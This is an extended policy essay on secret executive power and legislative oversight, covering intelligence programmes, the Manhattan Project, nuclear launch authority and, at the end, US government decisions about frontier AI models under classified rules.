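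The committee's staff checked 20 cases in which the CIA had said coercion worked. They concluded that in every case the agency already had the information from elsewhere, the detainee's information had played no part, or the plot was not a real threat. The CIA disputed much of the report, and most Republicans on the committee opposed it. The Republicans had withdrawn from the work in 2009, when the Justice Department widened a criminal investigation. That investigation also stopped the staff from interviewing CIA officers, so the report relies on documents and on interviews that the agency had recorded earlier. Its conclusions about what coercion achieved are therefore more contested than its account of what Congress heard and when, which the committee could check against its own transcripts.

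The investigation shows what a committee can do with its own staff and the original records, but the work was difficult and slow. The staff had to use computers at a CIA site, and in 2014 the agency's inspector general found that CIA employees had improperly searched the part of the network set aside for the committee's staff. The report came out nearly six years after the programme ended.

The law probably did not allow such narrow notice in either case. According to Secrecy News, Dennis Blair, the director of national intelligence in 2009, told the Senate that neither the surveillance nor the interrogation programme was a covert action, so the Gang of Eight limits should not have applied to them. Hayden gave a conflicting account of the interrogation programme, and officials had acted for years without settling which rule applied.

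### Bulk telephone records

Another part of the 2001 surveillance programme collected the numbers, times and durations of Americans' telephone calls, but not the conversations. From May 2006 the government collected these records under orders from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which meets in secret. The court relied on section 215 of the Patriot Act, which let investigators demand records "relevant" to a terrorism investigation. The government persuaded the court that nearly everyone's call records were relevant, because analysts might need to search them later.

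Far more legislators could learn about this programme than about the other two. The intelligence and judiciary committees received classified reports, and the executive prepared briefing papers for every member before Congress voted on renewing section 215. Kastrenakes, in *US declassifies three files on secret NSA data collection*, describes two of these papers, which officials released in 2013. But the papers reached members through the intelligence committees. Robertson, in *House Intelligence Committee kept Congress in the dark about NSA spying*, reports Representative Justin Amash's complaint that the House committee did not pass the 2011 letter on to the rest of the House. The House extended the law in May 2011 by 250 votes to 153, and many newly elected members did not know how the government was interpreting it.

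Senator Ron Wyden, who sat on the intelligence committee, did know and objected, but secrecy rules limited him to hints. He warned the Senate in 2011 that Americans would be angry when they discovered how the government had interpreted the Patriot Act. At an open hearing in March 2013, he asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper said no, "not wittingly". Wyden knew the answer was false but could not say why in public. Three months later Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked one of the court's orders.

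A federal privacy board reported in 2014 that it had found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the National Security Agency's bulk collection of phone records had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. An appeals court held in 2015 that section 215 of the Patriot Act had never authorised the collection, and Congress ended it in its existing form that summer.

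This case suggests that fuller briefings are not enough. The committees had the main facts for years, and most of their members supported the programme. Once the public knew about it, enough members of Congress changed their minds to pass a law.

### Why legislators look away

In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984), Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz distinguished two ways for legislators to oversee an agency. In "police patrol" oversight, legislators look for problems themselves by inspecting a sample of the agency's work. In "fire alarm" oversight, they give citizens and interest groups the means to find out what the agency is doing and to complain, and they step in when someone complains. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that Congress sensibly prefers fire alarms because they take little of members' time and direct them to problems that voters care about.

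Secrecy keeps most people from alerting legislators to problems, because they don't know they have been affected. A farmer who loses a subsidy can complain to a member of Congress, but Americans whose telephone records the NSA had collected did not know about it. In all three cases, the most prominent warning was a leak to the press. Such leaks are usually illegal, and their timing is up to the leaker. The intelligence committees therefore have to look for problems themselves, which is the kind of oversight that members have the least reason to do.

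Amy Zegart's *Eyes on Spies* (2011) explains why members of Congress do so little to oversee intelligence. The work wins few votes because most districts have little or no intelligence industry, the interest groups are weak, and a member who fixes a secret problem cannot take public credit for it. Expertise takes years to build, yet House rules limit how long most members may serve on the intelligence committee, and the Senate had a similar limit until 2004. The intelligence committees authorise spending, but the appropriations committees provide the money, so an agency that loses an argument with one can try the other. Zegart thinks much of this is Congress's own doing, since members could change the rules but would have to take power from colleagues on other committees. In 2004 the 9/11 Commission called congressional oversight of intelligence "dysfunctional" and urged Congress to combine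 the authorising and appropriating powers in one committee, but Congress did not do so.

Other committees have an interest in secret programmes but less access to them. At a House Judiciary Committee hearing in April 2006, Gonzales, by then attorney general, repeatedly answered that information was classified, and held that only the intelligence committees should handle such matters. The Federation of American Scientists quotes the frustrated Republican chairman, James Sensenbrenner, who asked how his committee could do its job if Gonzales answered every pointed question that way.

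### Influence that outsiders cannot see

Defenders of closed committees answer that the public record is a biased sample, because operations that a committee quietly stopped, or that an agency never proposed because it expected opposition, produce no scandal. Peter Hoekstra, the top Republican on the House intelligence committee, said in 2009 that he had once complained to Bush and got a policy changed. He called it "nuts" for members to say they could do nothing.

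The committees can influence intelligence work through its funding. The CIA can use a contingency reserve to start a covert action without asking Congress, but it generally has to return to Congress each year to refill the reserve. Agencies may not spend money on an intelligence activity for which Congress has denied funds. In 1982 the House committee used the classified annex of an intelligence bill to forbid spending aimed at overthrowing Nicaragua's government, months before Congress passed the restriction openly. In the early 2000s the Senate committee voted repeatedly to cancel a costly stealth satellite, but the appropriations committees kept funding it. The director of national intelligence cancelled it in 2007.

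These examples only partly support the defenders. They show that committees do fight over programmes in private and sometimes win, but the Reagan administration evaded the Nicaragua restriction, and the satellite programme continued for years after the committee with the expertise had turned against it. Congress's leverage is also weak when only a few leaders know of a programme, because they cannot tell the colleagues whose votes they need what the vote is about. When the Congressional Research Service reviewed the Gang of Eight in 2013, it could not establish from the public record whether the eight had ever chosen to inform the full committees, as the 1980 act's drafters had expected them to do.

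### Britain's committee

Britain's legislative overseers have less power than their American counterparts but more equal access to secret material. Parliament created the Intelligence and Security Committee by statute in 1994 and strengthened it in 2013. The prime minister nominates its nine members from both Houses after consulting the leader of the opposition, and Parliament appoints them. All nine normally see the same material, with no equivalent of the Gang of Eight. But the committee has no right to advance notice of operations and generally examines them only afterwards. It does not set the agencies' budgets, ministers can withhold some information from it, and the prime minister can remove sensitive passages from its reports.

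That last power also gives the prime minister some control over when the committee's reports come out. The committee sent Boris Johnson its report on Russian interference in October 2019, but the public did not see it until July 2020, after a general election.

The British committee, like its American counterpart, was misled about detainees until its staff could search the files, although the two work under very different constitutions. In 2007 it found no evidence that British agencies had been complicit in secret CIA transfers of prisoners. After it gained stronger powers and went through the original records, it reported in 2018 that British personnel had continued to supply questions or intelligence to foreign services in 232 cases after they knew of or suspected mistreatment. Even then, it ended its inquiry early because the government would not let it question the officers it needed.

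### Recurring failures

Of the failures in intelligence oversight, late notice to Congress is the easiest to justify. A rescue team may die if word gets out, and Congress wrote the Gang of Eight rule for cases of that kind. The justification is weaker when a programme runs for years. Notice can also be restricted outside intelligence work. A separate law requires the Defense Department to report its special access programmes to the defence committees, but lets the secretary limit the details of the most sensitive ones to each committee's chair and senior minority member. Managers who can choose when to tell Congress about a secret programme will be tempted to wait until the money is spent and stopping looks wasteful.

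The lack of technical staff has little to do with intelligence itself. Rockefeller needed a lawyer and an engineer, and would have needed them just as much for a secret weapon or a secret test of an AI model. Officials restrict staff access because each additional person might leak, but hundreds of executive employees had access to the surveillance programme while Rockefeller still could not consult one adviser. Congressional negotiators had said in 1991 that the executive should restrict access within its own ranks as strictly as it did in Congress. Designers of AI oversight bodies would also have to decide which experts get clearance.

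Classification keeps members of Congress from discussing what they learn, whether or not the subject is intelligence. The Constitution protects them from prosecution for what they say in debate, but members who disclosed classified information on their own could lose a committee seat and any future access. Since 1976, the Senate has had a procedure for releasing classified information over a president's objection, but it has never released anything through it. Intelligence adds one further constraint, because material from a foreign government usually comes with that government's conditions on sharing it.

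Overseers' dependence on the agency's own account is the hardest failure to fix. The agency chooses the briefers and keeps the records, and overseers cannot request a record, such as a videotape, that they don't know exists. The problem is worse in espionage because the targets are usually abroad and often unaware of it. A secret decision about a commercial AI model has more witnesses, because the company knows what the government told it to do and its engineers can often tell whether the official account makes sense. If the state built the model itself, nearly everyone who could contradict the agency would work for the agency.

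## What does control of nuclear weapons show about secret executive power?

The US government built the atomic bomb in plants it owned, employed nearly everyone who worked there either directly or through contractors, and told only a handful of legislators what the plants were for. After the war, Congress created an unusually powerful committee to oversee the secret work, while presidents kept sole authority to decide whether to use the bomb.

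### Two billion dollars

Franklin Roosevelt approved full-scale work on the Manhattan Project, the army's programme to build the atomic bomb, on 28 December 1942. It eventually cost more than $2 billion, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. At first the War Department paid for it with money that Congress had voted under broader headings. Robert Patterson (1945), the under secretary of war, explained in *Memorandum for the Secretary of War* that this money came from the Army Corps of Engineers and from a fund for "expediting production" that he supervised.

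By 1944 officials feared that Germany was ahead, and they decided to ask Congress for money specifically for the bomb. The reporter Catie Edmondson reconstructs what followed in Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*. In February Secretary of War Henry Stimson visited House Speaker Sam Rayburn and the two House party leaders, John McCormack and Joseph Martin. He brought George Marshall, the army's chief of staff, whose reputation impressed them. In June Stimson met four senators: the party leaders, Alben Barkley and Wallace White, and Elmer Thomas and Styles Bridges, who dealt with military spending. An official phoned one senator an hour beforehand and told him not to tell even his staff where he was going.

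Stimson asked these men to hide the money and to discourage questions about it. Congress approved $800 million under the heading "expediting production", and Edmondson found nobody in the floor debates who asked what the phrase meant. Rayburn later recalled catching one of the informed members talking to a reporter. Rayburn told the reporter that a good American would not write about it, and the reporter did not.

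Accounts differ on how many legislators knew. Edmondson counts seven or eight, while the Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations* repeats an older account in which four committee chairmen handled the requests. The difference may depend partly on what counts as knowing. Patterson's memo shows that members of a House appropriations subcommittee had heard in closed session that a secret project needed large sums, but had not heard what it was making.

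Senator Harry Truman led a committee investigating waste in war spending. When it decided to inspect the Manhattan Project's site near Pasco, Washington, the War Department refused. Secretary of War Henry Stimson persuaded Truman to drop the inquiry, according to the National Constitution Center's *On this day, FDR approves funding the Manhattan Project*. Edmondson sums up Stimson's message as a request for trust.

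Albert Engel, a Republican congressman who paid for his own trips to look for waste at military sites, was more persistent. In February 1945 he threatened to demand an investigation. By then the project had spent $1.2 billion and employed 120,000 people. Patterson met Engel and two colleagues, assured them that the project was the army's most important, and said that he himself did not know what it was. He then advised Stimson to show Engel a rough breakdown of what the army had spent on land, housing and roads, which Patterson thought would satisfy Engel for the time being. Engel eventually visited the plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, wrote that the visiting congressmen were so impressed that they asked whether he needed more money, but Edmondson treats Groves's recollections with caution.

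Congress's control of spending was therefore of little use. Engel could ask whether a road had cost too much, but not whether the country should pursue the project it served. The same precautions worked less well against the Soviet Union, which had a spy, the physicist Klaus Fuchs, in the project's laboratory at Los Alamos.

Secrecy also narrowed the president's choices. Truman learned of the bomb only after Roosevelt died in April 1945. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) describes the 45-minute briefing that Stimson and Groves gave him on 25 April. The memo Truman read treated it as settled that the air force would use the bomb on Japan. Groves drafted the bombing order in July, and Stimson and Marshall approved it. Truman could have stopped it, but Groves later described Truman's part as "one of noninterference". A president who learns of a programme only four months before it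 produces a weapon has little time to form his own view, especially when everyone who briefs him has spent years on it.

### The committee that knew everything

In the autumn of 1945 the War Department drafted a bill that would have kept the military closely involved in atomic energy. Truman supported it at first but privately withdrew his support because it limited the president's power to dismiss the people in charge. Congress instead passed Senator Brien McMahon's bill, the Atomic Energy Act, which Truman signed on 1 August 1946. The act gave control of atomic energy to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission and made the production of fissionable material, the fuel for bombs and reactors, a government monopoly.

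The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 also created Restricted Data, the category of nuclear information that is secret from the moment it exists. This was less strange then than it sounds now, because if only the government could make fissile material, nearly everyone who learned something important about it would already be working for the government.

Some members of Congress worried about the Atomic Energy Commission they were creating. Clare Boothe Luce, a Republican congresswoman, spoke of its "vast dictatorial domestic powers". In response, Congress created the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with nine members from each chamber and no more than five of each nine from one party. Every bill on atomic energy went to the committee. When the House and Senate passed different versions, its members sat on both sides of the negotiation. It employed about 20 staff when the law allowed most committees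 four professionals and six clerks.

The Atomic Energy Commission had to keep Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy "fully and currently informed". In 1954 Congress extended this duty to the Defense Department's atomic work and required every other agency to give the committee any atomic energy information it requested. From 1951, some decisions, such as exchanging Restricted Data with another country, could not take effect until the committee had had 30 days to object. (The Supreme Court ended vetoes of this type in 1983.) The committee could also classify its own documents.

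Congress later used the same phrase, "fully and currently informed", for the intelligence committees, which have had far less success with it. The joint committee insisted on seeing proposals while they were still pending, and its members could serve for decades. It could also put pressure on officials who withheld information. Lewis Strauss, the commission's chairman from 1953, withheld some material as confidential advice to the president. Strauss had already angered Senator Clinton Anderson, partly by refusing to support the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer against charges of disloyalty, and Anderson led a long fight over the withheld information. Strauss declined a second term in 1958. The committee made his successor promise to run the commission the way it wanted before it agreed to confirm him.

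The Congressional Research Service quotes an admirer of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy who credited it with the decision to develop the hydrogen bomb, with saving the first nuclear submarine from hostile admirals, and with almost all domestic progress in atomic power. All of this credit is for getting things built. Harold Green and Allen Rosenthal, who published a study of the committee in 1961, thought its essence was a "positive sense of mission". They also found that it settled many important questions by negotiating with the executive, so the public and the rest of Congress never debated them.

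Other legislators could not easily check the joint committee's judgement. Senator Stuart Symington sat on the Armed Services Committee for 18 years without learning how many atomic weapons the military had or where it kept them. He found out when he joined the joint committee in 1971, and was shocked at how close its staff were to the navy's nuclear submarine programme.

By then the public was asking whether reactors were safe, and the Atomic Energy Commission was both promoting and regulating them. Congress split up the commission in 1974. Two years later the advocacy group Common Cause called the joint committee a "huckster for the nuclear power industry". The phrase is unkind to members who openly and sincerely believed in nuclear power, but the committee controlled nearly all the information that might have challenged that belief, and few members had a reason to look for it. Congress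 voted to abolish the committee in August 1977, and the act became law on 20 September, according to U.S. Code records.

The committee avoided most of the failures seen in intelligence oversight. It had expert staff, early notice and real leverage, but it shared the goals of the agency it oversaw.

### A secret that nobody stole

After 1954, national policy turned towards civilian reactors, and more people outside government had reason to study nuclear physics. In 1979, a court had to decide whether the state could keep secret something a private citizen had worked out.

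Howard Morland, a journalist, had written an article for *The Progressive*, a small political magazine, on how a hydrogen bomb works. He and the magazine said he had drawn on public material. The government replied that this made no difference, arguing in a brief quoted by the New York Law Journal that Morland's original work could still be Restricted Data, under a concept "known as 'classified at birth'". It also claimed that facts that were harmless separately could become dangerous when combined.

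In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), Judge Robert Warren blocked a magazine from publishing the technical passages of an article. As far as he knew, this was the first order of its kind against a publication in American history. He did not think the article would let anyone build a bomb in a basement, since that takes a large industry and many scientists, but he thought it could help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends. He reasoned that a later court could correct the mistake if he wrongly silenced the magazine, but that wrongly allowing publication might lead to nuclear war. He called this the "disparity of risk".

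Warren also had to distinguish his case from that of the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War that the Supreme Court had let newspapers print in 1971. He wrote that the history was about the past and that the government had shown little harm beyond embarrassment. The most important difference was that Congress had passed a specific statute against disclosing Restricted Data. He saw no plausible reason why citizens needed the engineering details to debate nuclear policy.

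The judge's reasoning is hard to limit to this case, because almost any restriction on speech looks small beside even a slight chance of annihilation. A judge also has no good way to estimate that chance when the experts disagree, as they did here. Morland argued that secrecy kept citizens from forming opinions about nuclear weapons. One can accept this about secrecy in general and still doubt that citizens needed a description of the bomb's insides to form those opinions.

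At a closed hearing in June, Warren considered the magazine's request to lift the order and denied it. Other newspapers then published the information, and the government dropped its case. *The Progressive* printed the article that November, according to Middle Tennessee State University's *United States v. Progressive Inc*. No appeals court ruled on whether the Constitution allows the government to treat an idea as secret from the moment someone conceives it.

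### One person's decision

On 10 August 1945, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, Groves reported in a memo that a third bomb would soon be ready. Marshall wrote on the memo that nobody was to release the bomb over Japan "without express authority from the President". Truman told his cabinet that the thought of killing another 100,000 people was too horrible.

Presidential control began as a restraint. In 1948 Truman refused to hand the weapons over to the military because he did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" to decide when to use one. That September the National Security Council adopted a policy that the president alone would decide whether to use them. The policy still applies, but during the Cold War the main reason for it changed from preventing a launch to launching fast enough to answer a Soviet attack.

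If the United States detected incoming missiles today, Knight-Boyle explains, the process would run roughly as follows:

1. Satellites detect the heat of the rockets. Warning teams judge whether the attack is real and alert senior officers, who bring in the president.
2. Advisers join by secure line, if officials can reach them. The head of Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, describes the options. These come from a book of prepared plans that a military aide carries in a briefcase known as the football.
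3. The president chooses a plan, asks for a different one or waits. To give an order, the president reads out a code from a card to prove who is speaking.
4. The command centre at the Pentagon turns the order into an encrypted message of about 150 characters, which can take a minute.
5. Crews compare the codes in the message with codes in their own safes. Land-based missiles can leave about two minutes after the order arrives, and submarine missiles after about 15.

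The president can order a nuclear launch without anyone else's agreement at any stage. Five two-person crews control each squadron of 50 land-based missiles, and any two crews can launch them even if the other three refuse. A missile from Russia would take around 30 minutes to arrive, and a Congressional Research Service brief on launch authority cites estimates that the president would have less than ten minutes to decide.

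### Eisenhower's instructions

For part of the Cold War, the public rule about who could order the use of nuclear weapons was incomplete. Dwight Eisenhower worried that an attack might kill or cut off the president before anyone could respond, so in 1956 he gave air defence forces advance permission to use nuclear weapons against bombers attacking the United States. By the end of 1959 he had approved wider instructions for top commanders, including those of the Strategic Air Command and of US forces in Europe.

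*First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr, 2001) describes when commanders could use nuclear weapons without the president's approval. A commander could act if there was no time or no way to reach the president, and if enemy forces had struck US territory or made a major attack on American forces abroad. The instructions did not clearly separate nuclear attacks from conventional ones, so if Soviet tanks had overrun the Americans in West Germany, the general there could have used nuclear weapons first. Eisenhower himself tightened the wording several times to prevent a launch caused by accident or misinformation.

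Eisenhower wanted only six or seven commanders to read the instructions, and each would have to certify that he had shown them to no one. His secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, feared that allied governments would find out and try to restrict the weapons on their soil or expel American forces. The secrecy therefore also protected the policy from objections by governments whose citizens it put at risk.

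John F. Kennedy left Eisenhower's instructions in force, even after his national security adviser warned him in January 1961 that a subordinate commander who could not reach him might start a nuclear war in response to a Russian attack. Another set of orders called for a "full nuclear response" against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack, whether or not both countries had taken part. Lyndon Johnson's advisers unanimously urged him to change these orders in October 1968, and he did. The last formal delegation apparently ended in 1992.

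Scholars first wrote about the instructions in the early 1980s. The National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998) published the first documents proving they had existed. The archive, a private research group, requested the text in 1993 and received it in 2001 with some passages still missing, apparently because they related to current war plans. In Pozen's terms, the instructions were a deep secret for more than 20 years, because voters who thought only the president could start a nuclear war had no reason to ask about exceptions.

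### The argument over sole authority

In 2017 the Senate Foreign Relations Committee held a hearing on who can order a nuclear strike. Peter Feaver, a political scientist who had served on the National Security Council staff, testified that the system is built for speed when the military wakes the president with news of an attack. If the president instead wakes the military to ask for a strike, he said, many people have to cooperate, and their questions would slow the process. But he also said that officers presume an order from above is legal. Senator Ed Markey was not reassured, and said that the public should not have to rely on generals or "a set of protocols" for protection against a president.

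Officers must refuse an illegal order, but in practice only the head of Strategic Command and the staff of the command centre would know enough to judge whether an order is legal. A crew in an underground bunker sees a code and not the reason for it. The Congressional Research Service thinks that legal doubts would more likely lead to discussion and a changed order than to a refusal. Greg Weaver, a former Pentagon nuclear planner, told Knight-Boyle that he worried little about a president who goes mad when there is no crisis. He said there is much less protection against one who behaves erratically in a war.

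Frightened officials have improvised checks on the president's power to launch nuclear weapons. In 1974 James Schlesinger, the defence secretary, told officers to consult him or Henry Kissinger if Richard Nixon ordered a launch. General Mark Milley asked officers for something similar in the last days of Donald Trump's first term. Neither Schlesinger nor Milley had the authority to stop an order. A secret and unofficial limit on the president is also a form of secret power, even if many people may be glad that the two men tried to impose one.

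Defenders of the president's sole authority to order a nuclear launch cite deterrence and civilian control. An enemy might be tempted to strike first if it thought U.S. leaders would spend an hour debating a response, and giving the decision to one elected official makes it clear whose order to follow. Defenders add that the president can launch quickly but does not have to, because submarines would survive an attack and leave time to wait for better information.

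Critics answer that false alarms have happened several times, and that ten minutes is too little time to recognise one. They also point out that the argument from speed applies only to retaliation. They accept that nobody could consult Congress while missiles were in the air, but a president who wants to use nuclear weapons first usually has time to consult someone.

Most current proposals therefore deal with first use. The Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act of 2025 would bar a first strike unless Congress had declared war and expressly authorised the strike. Another pair of bills would make it US policy never to use nuclear weapons first. A more modest House bill, which the Congressional Research Service also lists, would require the secretary of defence to notify Congress before a nuclear strike that the president ordered without a declaration of war, but would not give Congress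 a vote. All these bills will lapse if they don't pass before this Congress ends in January 2027. In 2017, the scholars Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman proposed that the defence secretary certify a first-use order as authentic and the attorney general certify it as lawful. They wanted officers to have clear legal backing, because a safeguard that depends on military disobedience is unreliable.

### Was it the weapon or the choices?

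The literary scholar Elaine Scarry argues in *Thermonuclear Monarchy* (2014) that nuclear weapons cannot coexist with constitutional government. The Constitution requires Congress to declare war, and she reads the Second Amendment as spreading the means of fighting across the population. A leader who wants a war must therefore persuade legislators to vote for it and citizens to fight it. Nuclear weapons let one person kill millions without persuading either group. She concludes that no procedure can fix this, so the country has to give up the weapons.

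In *Restricted Data* (2021), the historian Alex Wellerstein describes a much more contingent history, in which the physics of the bomb did not dictate the American system of secrecy. Physicists began keeping their work on fission secret before the government asked them to. Scientists and officials argued about secrecy from then on, and the rules changed as their fears and politics changed.

The history above mostly favours Wellerstein on information and on the details of command. Presidents tightened, loosened and again tightened their control of the same weapon, and Congress once demanded and received nearly everything. Kennedy said in 1962 that there was no logical reason why the president should hold the decision, and that "History had given him this power". But the history supports Scarry on one large point, because no arrangement in eight decades has given Congress a vote on a launch.

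### What carries over to AI

Scarry's argument depends on a weapon that one person can fire, but AI has no single moment of launch. A company releases a model on a date it chose weeks before, customers use it in millions of separate ways, and any harm may build up slowly. Officials who decide whether to allow a release or an export usually have time to consult a committee or an outside expert, so the ten-minute limit on a nuclear launch decision does not justify leaving the choice to one official. The case for letting one official decide is more plausible in an emergency, such as the discovery that criminals are using a model to hack into hospital computers. Even then, officials could act at once and justify themselves to someone else the next day, which is impossible with a missile.

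Private ownership also changes how legislators can oversee a project. Stimson eventually had to ask Congress for money, which gave Engel a budget to question. When investors pay for a model, legislators have no appropriation to examine, but they do have witnesses outside the government, who would have helped Engel. A government-run "Manhattan Project" for AI would restore the appropriation but lose many of those witnesses, and officials can easily disguise an appropriation, as they did in 1944.

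The case for secrecy is stronger for an AI model's weights than for ideas about how to train models. Somebody who stole the design of a hydrogen bomb in 1979 would still have needed the large industry that Warren described, but somebody who copies a model's weights needs only enough computers to run them. A government therefore has good reason to help companies guard the weights closely. Training ideas are more like Morland's article, because capable people elsewhere can work them out. A law that made such ideas secret from birth would cover thousands of engineers in private companies and universities, without the state monopoly that made the rule workable in 1946. It would also reopen the constitutional question left unanswered when the government dropped its case.

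Civilian use of AI makes the nuclear model of oversight harder to repeat. Most members of Congress knew and cared little about reactors, which helped the joint committee keep the subject to itself. AI models, by contrast, are used in constituents' offices and schools. The same model may help a bank repair its software and an intelligence service break into someone else's, so a restriction aimed at the intelligence service's use will also affect the bank's. But civilian customers can complain, which people near a secret weapons plant could not do.

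Oversight requires both access to secrets and independence from the people who keep them. The joint committee had access, but its main weakness was its lack of independence, and a committee overseeing AI could have the same problem. Even with clearances, engineers and early notice, it could fail if its members saw their job as beating China and its staff expected to work for the laboratories.

Eisenhower's instructions also show that secret rules in any field can leave the public mistaken about who may make a decision. Truman's White House announced in November 1950 that by law only the president could authorise the use of the bomb, and a careful reader in 1960 could not have learned that commanders now had permission in advance. NSPM-11 likewise has a public text and provides for a classified annex. The annex may contain only technical detail, but if it changed who may decide something,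 readers of the public text could not tell.

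## What has the US government decided about frontier AI under secret rules?

NSPM-11 is the second presidential memorandum on AI to provide for a classified annex. Joe Biden signed the first on 24 October 2024. Between the two memoranda, the government shifted responsibility for evaluating frontier models from a civilian institute towards the NSA. A week after NSPM-11, a private letter from the Commerce Department led Anthropic, a leading American developer, to switch off its two newest models for all customers worldwide.

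### The 2024 memorandum

Biden's memorandum put civilians in charge of most testing of frontier models. The Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute became the government's main contact for the companies. It was to test their models before and after release, with the companies' consent, for risks that included cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and a model's ability to act on its own. The White House wanted these tests unclassified. Other agencies were to add classified tests in their own fields, with the Department of Energy leading on nuclear risk.

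Classified testing makes the most sense for nuclear risk. A tester who marks a model's answers about bomb design as right or wrong confirms which designs would work, and the Atomic Energy Act already makes that information secret. It is harder to justify classifying an entire test of hacking ability, and in 2024 the civilian institute was supposed to run an unclassified one.

Biden's main stated reason for the effort was that the United States risked "losing ground to strategic competitors". He also expected foreign states to target American AI research through spies, investments and joint projects, and gave officials 90 days to recommend how the intelligence agencies could better detect such threats.

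According to the public text, the annex to Biden's memorandum covered further sensitive issues, "including" adversaries' use of AI. It seems to have had other subjects too, which the administration did not name. Trump's memorandum rescinded Biden's and its "associated guidance", so the annex presumably lapsed as well, but the new public text does not mention it.

The Biden administration also regulated frontier models openly. Its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 extended export controls to model weights, and any company could read the rule and work out whether it applied. In May 2025 Trump's Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule, saying it "would have stifled American innovation". When officials wanted to restrict a model a year later, they had no published model rule that they were willing to enforce.

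### The order of 2 June 2026

Section 3 of the June 2026 order gave the Treasury, Homeland Security and the Defense Department (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) 60 days, until 1 August, to set up the classified benchmarking and a voluntary framework for developers. The Commerce Department, whose institute had led the unclassified testing under Biden, now had only a consultative role.

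For a developer that takes part, the White House laid out roughly this sequence:

1. While the model is still in development, the developer asks the government whether it counts as a covered frontier model. The NSA director decides.
2. If it does, the developer gives the government access to it for up to 30 days.
3. The developer and the government together select "trusted partners", who get the model early so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.
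4. The developer releases the model more widely.

The 30 days come before the model's release to the trusted partners, not its public release, and the order does not limit how long those partners may have the model before the public does. The order also directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to covered models where appropriate, so the early group need not be only large companies.

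Another clause states that nothing in section 3 authorises a mandatory requirement for "licensing, preclearance, or permitting" of new models. This prevents officials from treating section 3 as the source of such a power, but it does not stop the government from requiring licences under other laws. The order's closing provisions preserve the powers agencies already have by statute, including those under export control law. Ten days later the Commerce Department used that law to impose a licence requirement on two frontier models.

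Only the order is public. The benchmark and threshold are classified, and the framework is unpublished. Trump said the design was voluntary because his administration refuses to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation". The order states that advanced AI brings new national security considerations but gives no specific reason for classifying the benchmark.

The same order gave officials 30 days to set up GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse for software flaws. AI models can now find flaws faster than programmers can repair them, and several organisations may be scanning the same software at once. The clearinghouse is meant to coordinate the scanning, check that reported flaws are real, decide which to fix first and help distribute the repairs. The Treasury leads it in consultation with the NSA and others, and companies join voluntarily.

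The clearinghouse's existence and duties are public, but publishing its list of unrepaired flaws would be reckless because attackers could use it. This secrecy should end by itself, since little is left to protect once users have installed a repair. The order leaves open whether the NSA, which also breaks into foreign computers, may withhold a flaw it wants to use.

### The Pentagon, Anthropic and NSPM-11

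Trump signed NSPM-11 three days after the order. Part of it reads like a response to a months-long dispute in which the Pentagon objected to extra guardrails Anthropic wanted on the military's use of its models. According to Fortune (2026), contract talks broke down and the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk in March, then began looking for other suppliers. Just Security dates the designation to February, so the two sources may be describing different steps. In May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight leading AI companies to put their systems on its classified networks. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* mentions these agreements but omits the companies' names and the terms on which the military may use their models.

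NSPM-11 does not mention Anthropic, but it requires agencies to make sure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can switch off, degrade or prevent the use of an AI system that the military depends on. A company also may not materially change such a system without the government's knowledge and approval. The administration has a fair point, since a commander whose software stops working during an operation may lose people. But the memorandum also takes away a developer's usual way of enforcing its terms of use, which is to cut off a customer who breaks them.

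Agencies must also terminate contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. This applies to subcontractors too. The policies cover rapid adoption and government control of the systems, but they also ban using AI for censorship or unlawful surveillance. As written, a company could lose its contracts for restricting the military or for helping it spy illegally. The memorandum does not define how many incidents make a pattern.

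An agency head can grant a waiver of up to a year if the government still needs the company, for example for an operation, for testing or for sharing intelligence about threats. The head must report each waiver in writing within 30 days to the national security adviser and the president's science and technology adviser. The White House did not also require agency heads to inform Congress or the public. An agency could therefore announce that it had cut ties with a company and keep using its model under a waiver that few people outside the executive branch knew about.

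The memorandum gave officials 90 days to draw up a plan for advanced computing, which should include new high-security computing sites and a range for testing AI in national security work. Both depend on money from Congress, so legislators will at least have a budget request to question. The NSA and other agencies were to submit standard methods for testing AI systems by early October, at whatever classification level suited them, with publication only "where appropriate".

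The classified annex was due on 3 September, the same day as a revised directive on autonomous weapons and a policy on governing AI in national security systems. There appears to be no public report that the White House has issued the annex. This is weak evidence about whether it did, because officials have no duty to announce a classified document and presidential deadlines often slip.

In its fact sheet, the administration says it replaced Biden's memorandum because that memorandum had burdened AI adoption with "ideological mandates" and left the military dependent on single vendors. The administration also calls civil liberties "non-negotiable". The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that NSPM-11 only "pays lip service" to constitutional rights and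 privacy. NSPM-11 does make commanders and agency heads responsible for protecting those rights. Whether anyone else can check their compliance depends largely on the governance policy, which must include some kind of reporting requirements.

### The directive of 12 June

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of organisations that used it to defend computer systems under Project Glasswing. Fable 5 was for the public, and its safeguards included classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block dangerous requests. Anthropic reported that the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and outside firms had helped test those safeguards for thousands of hours in total before the launch.

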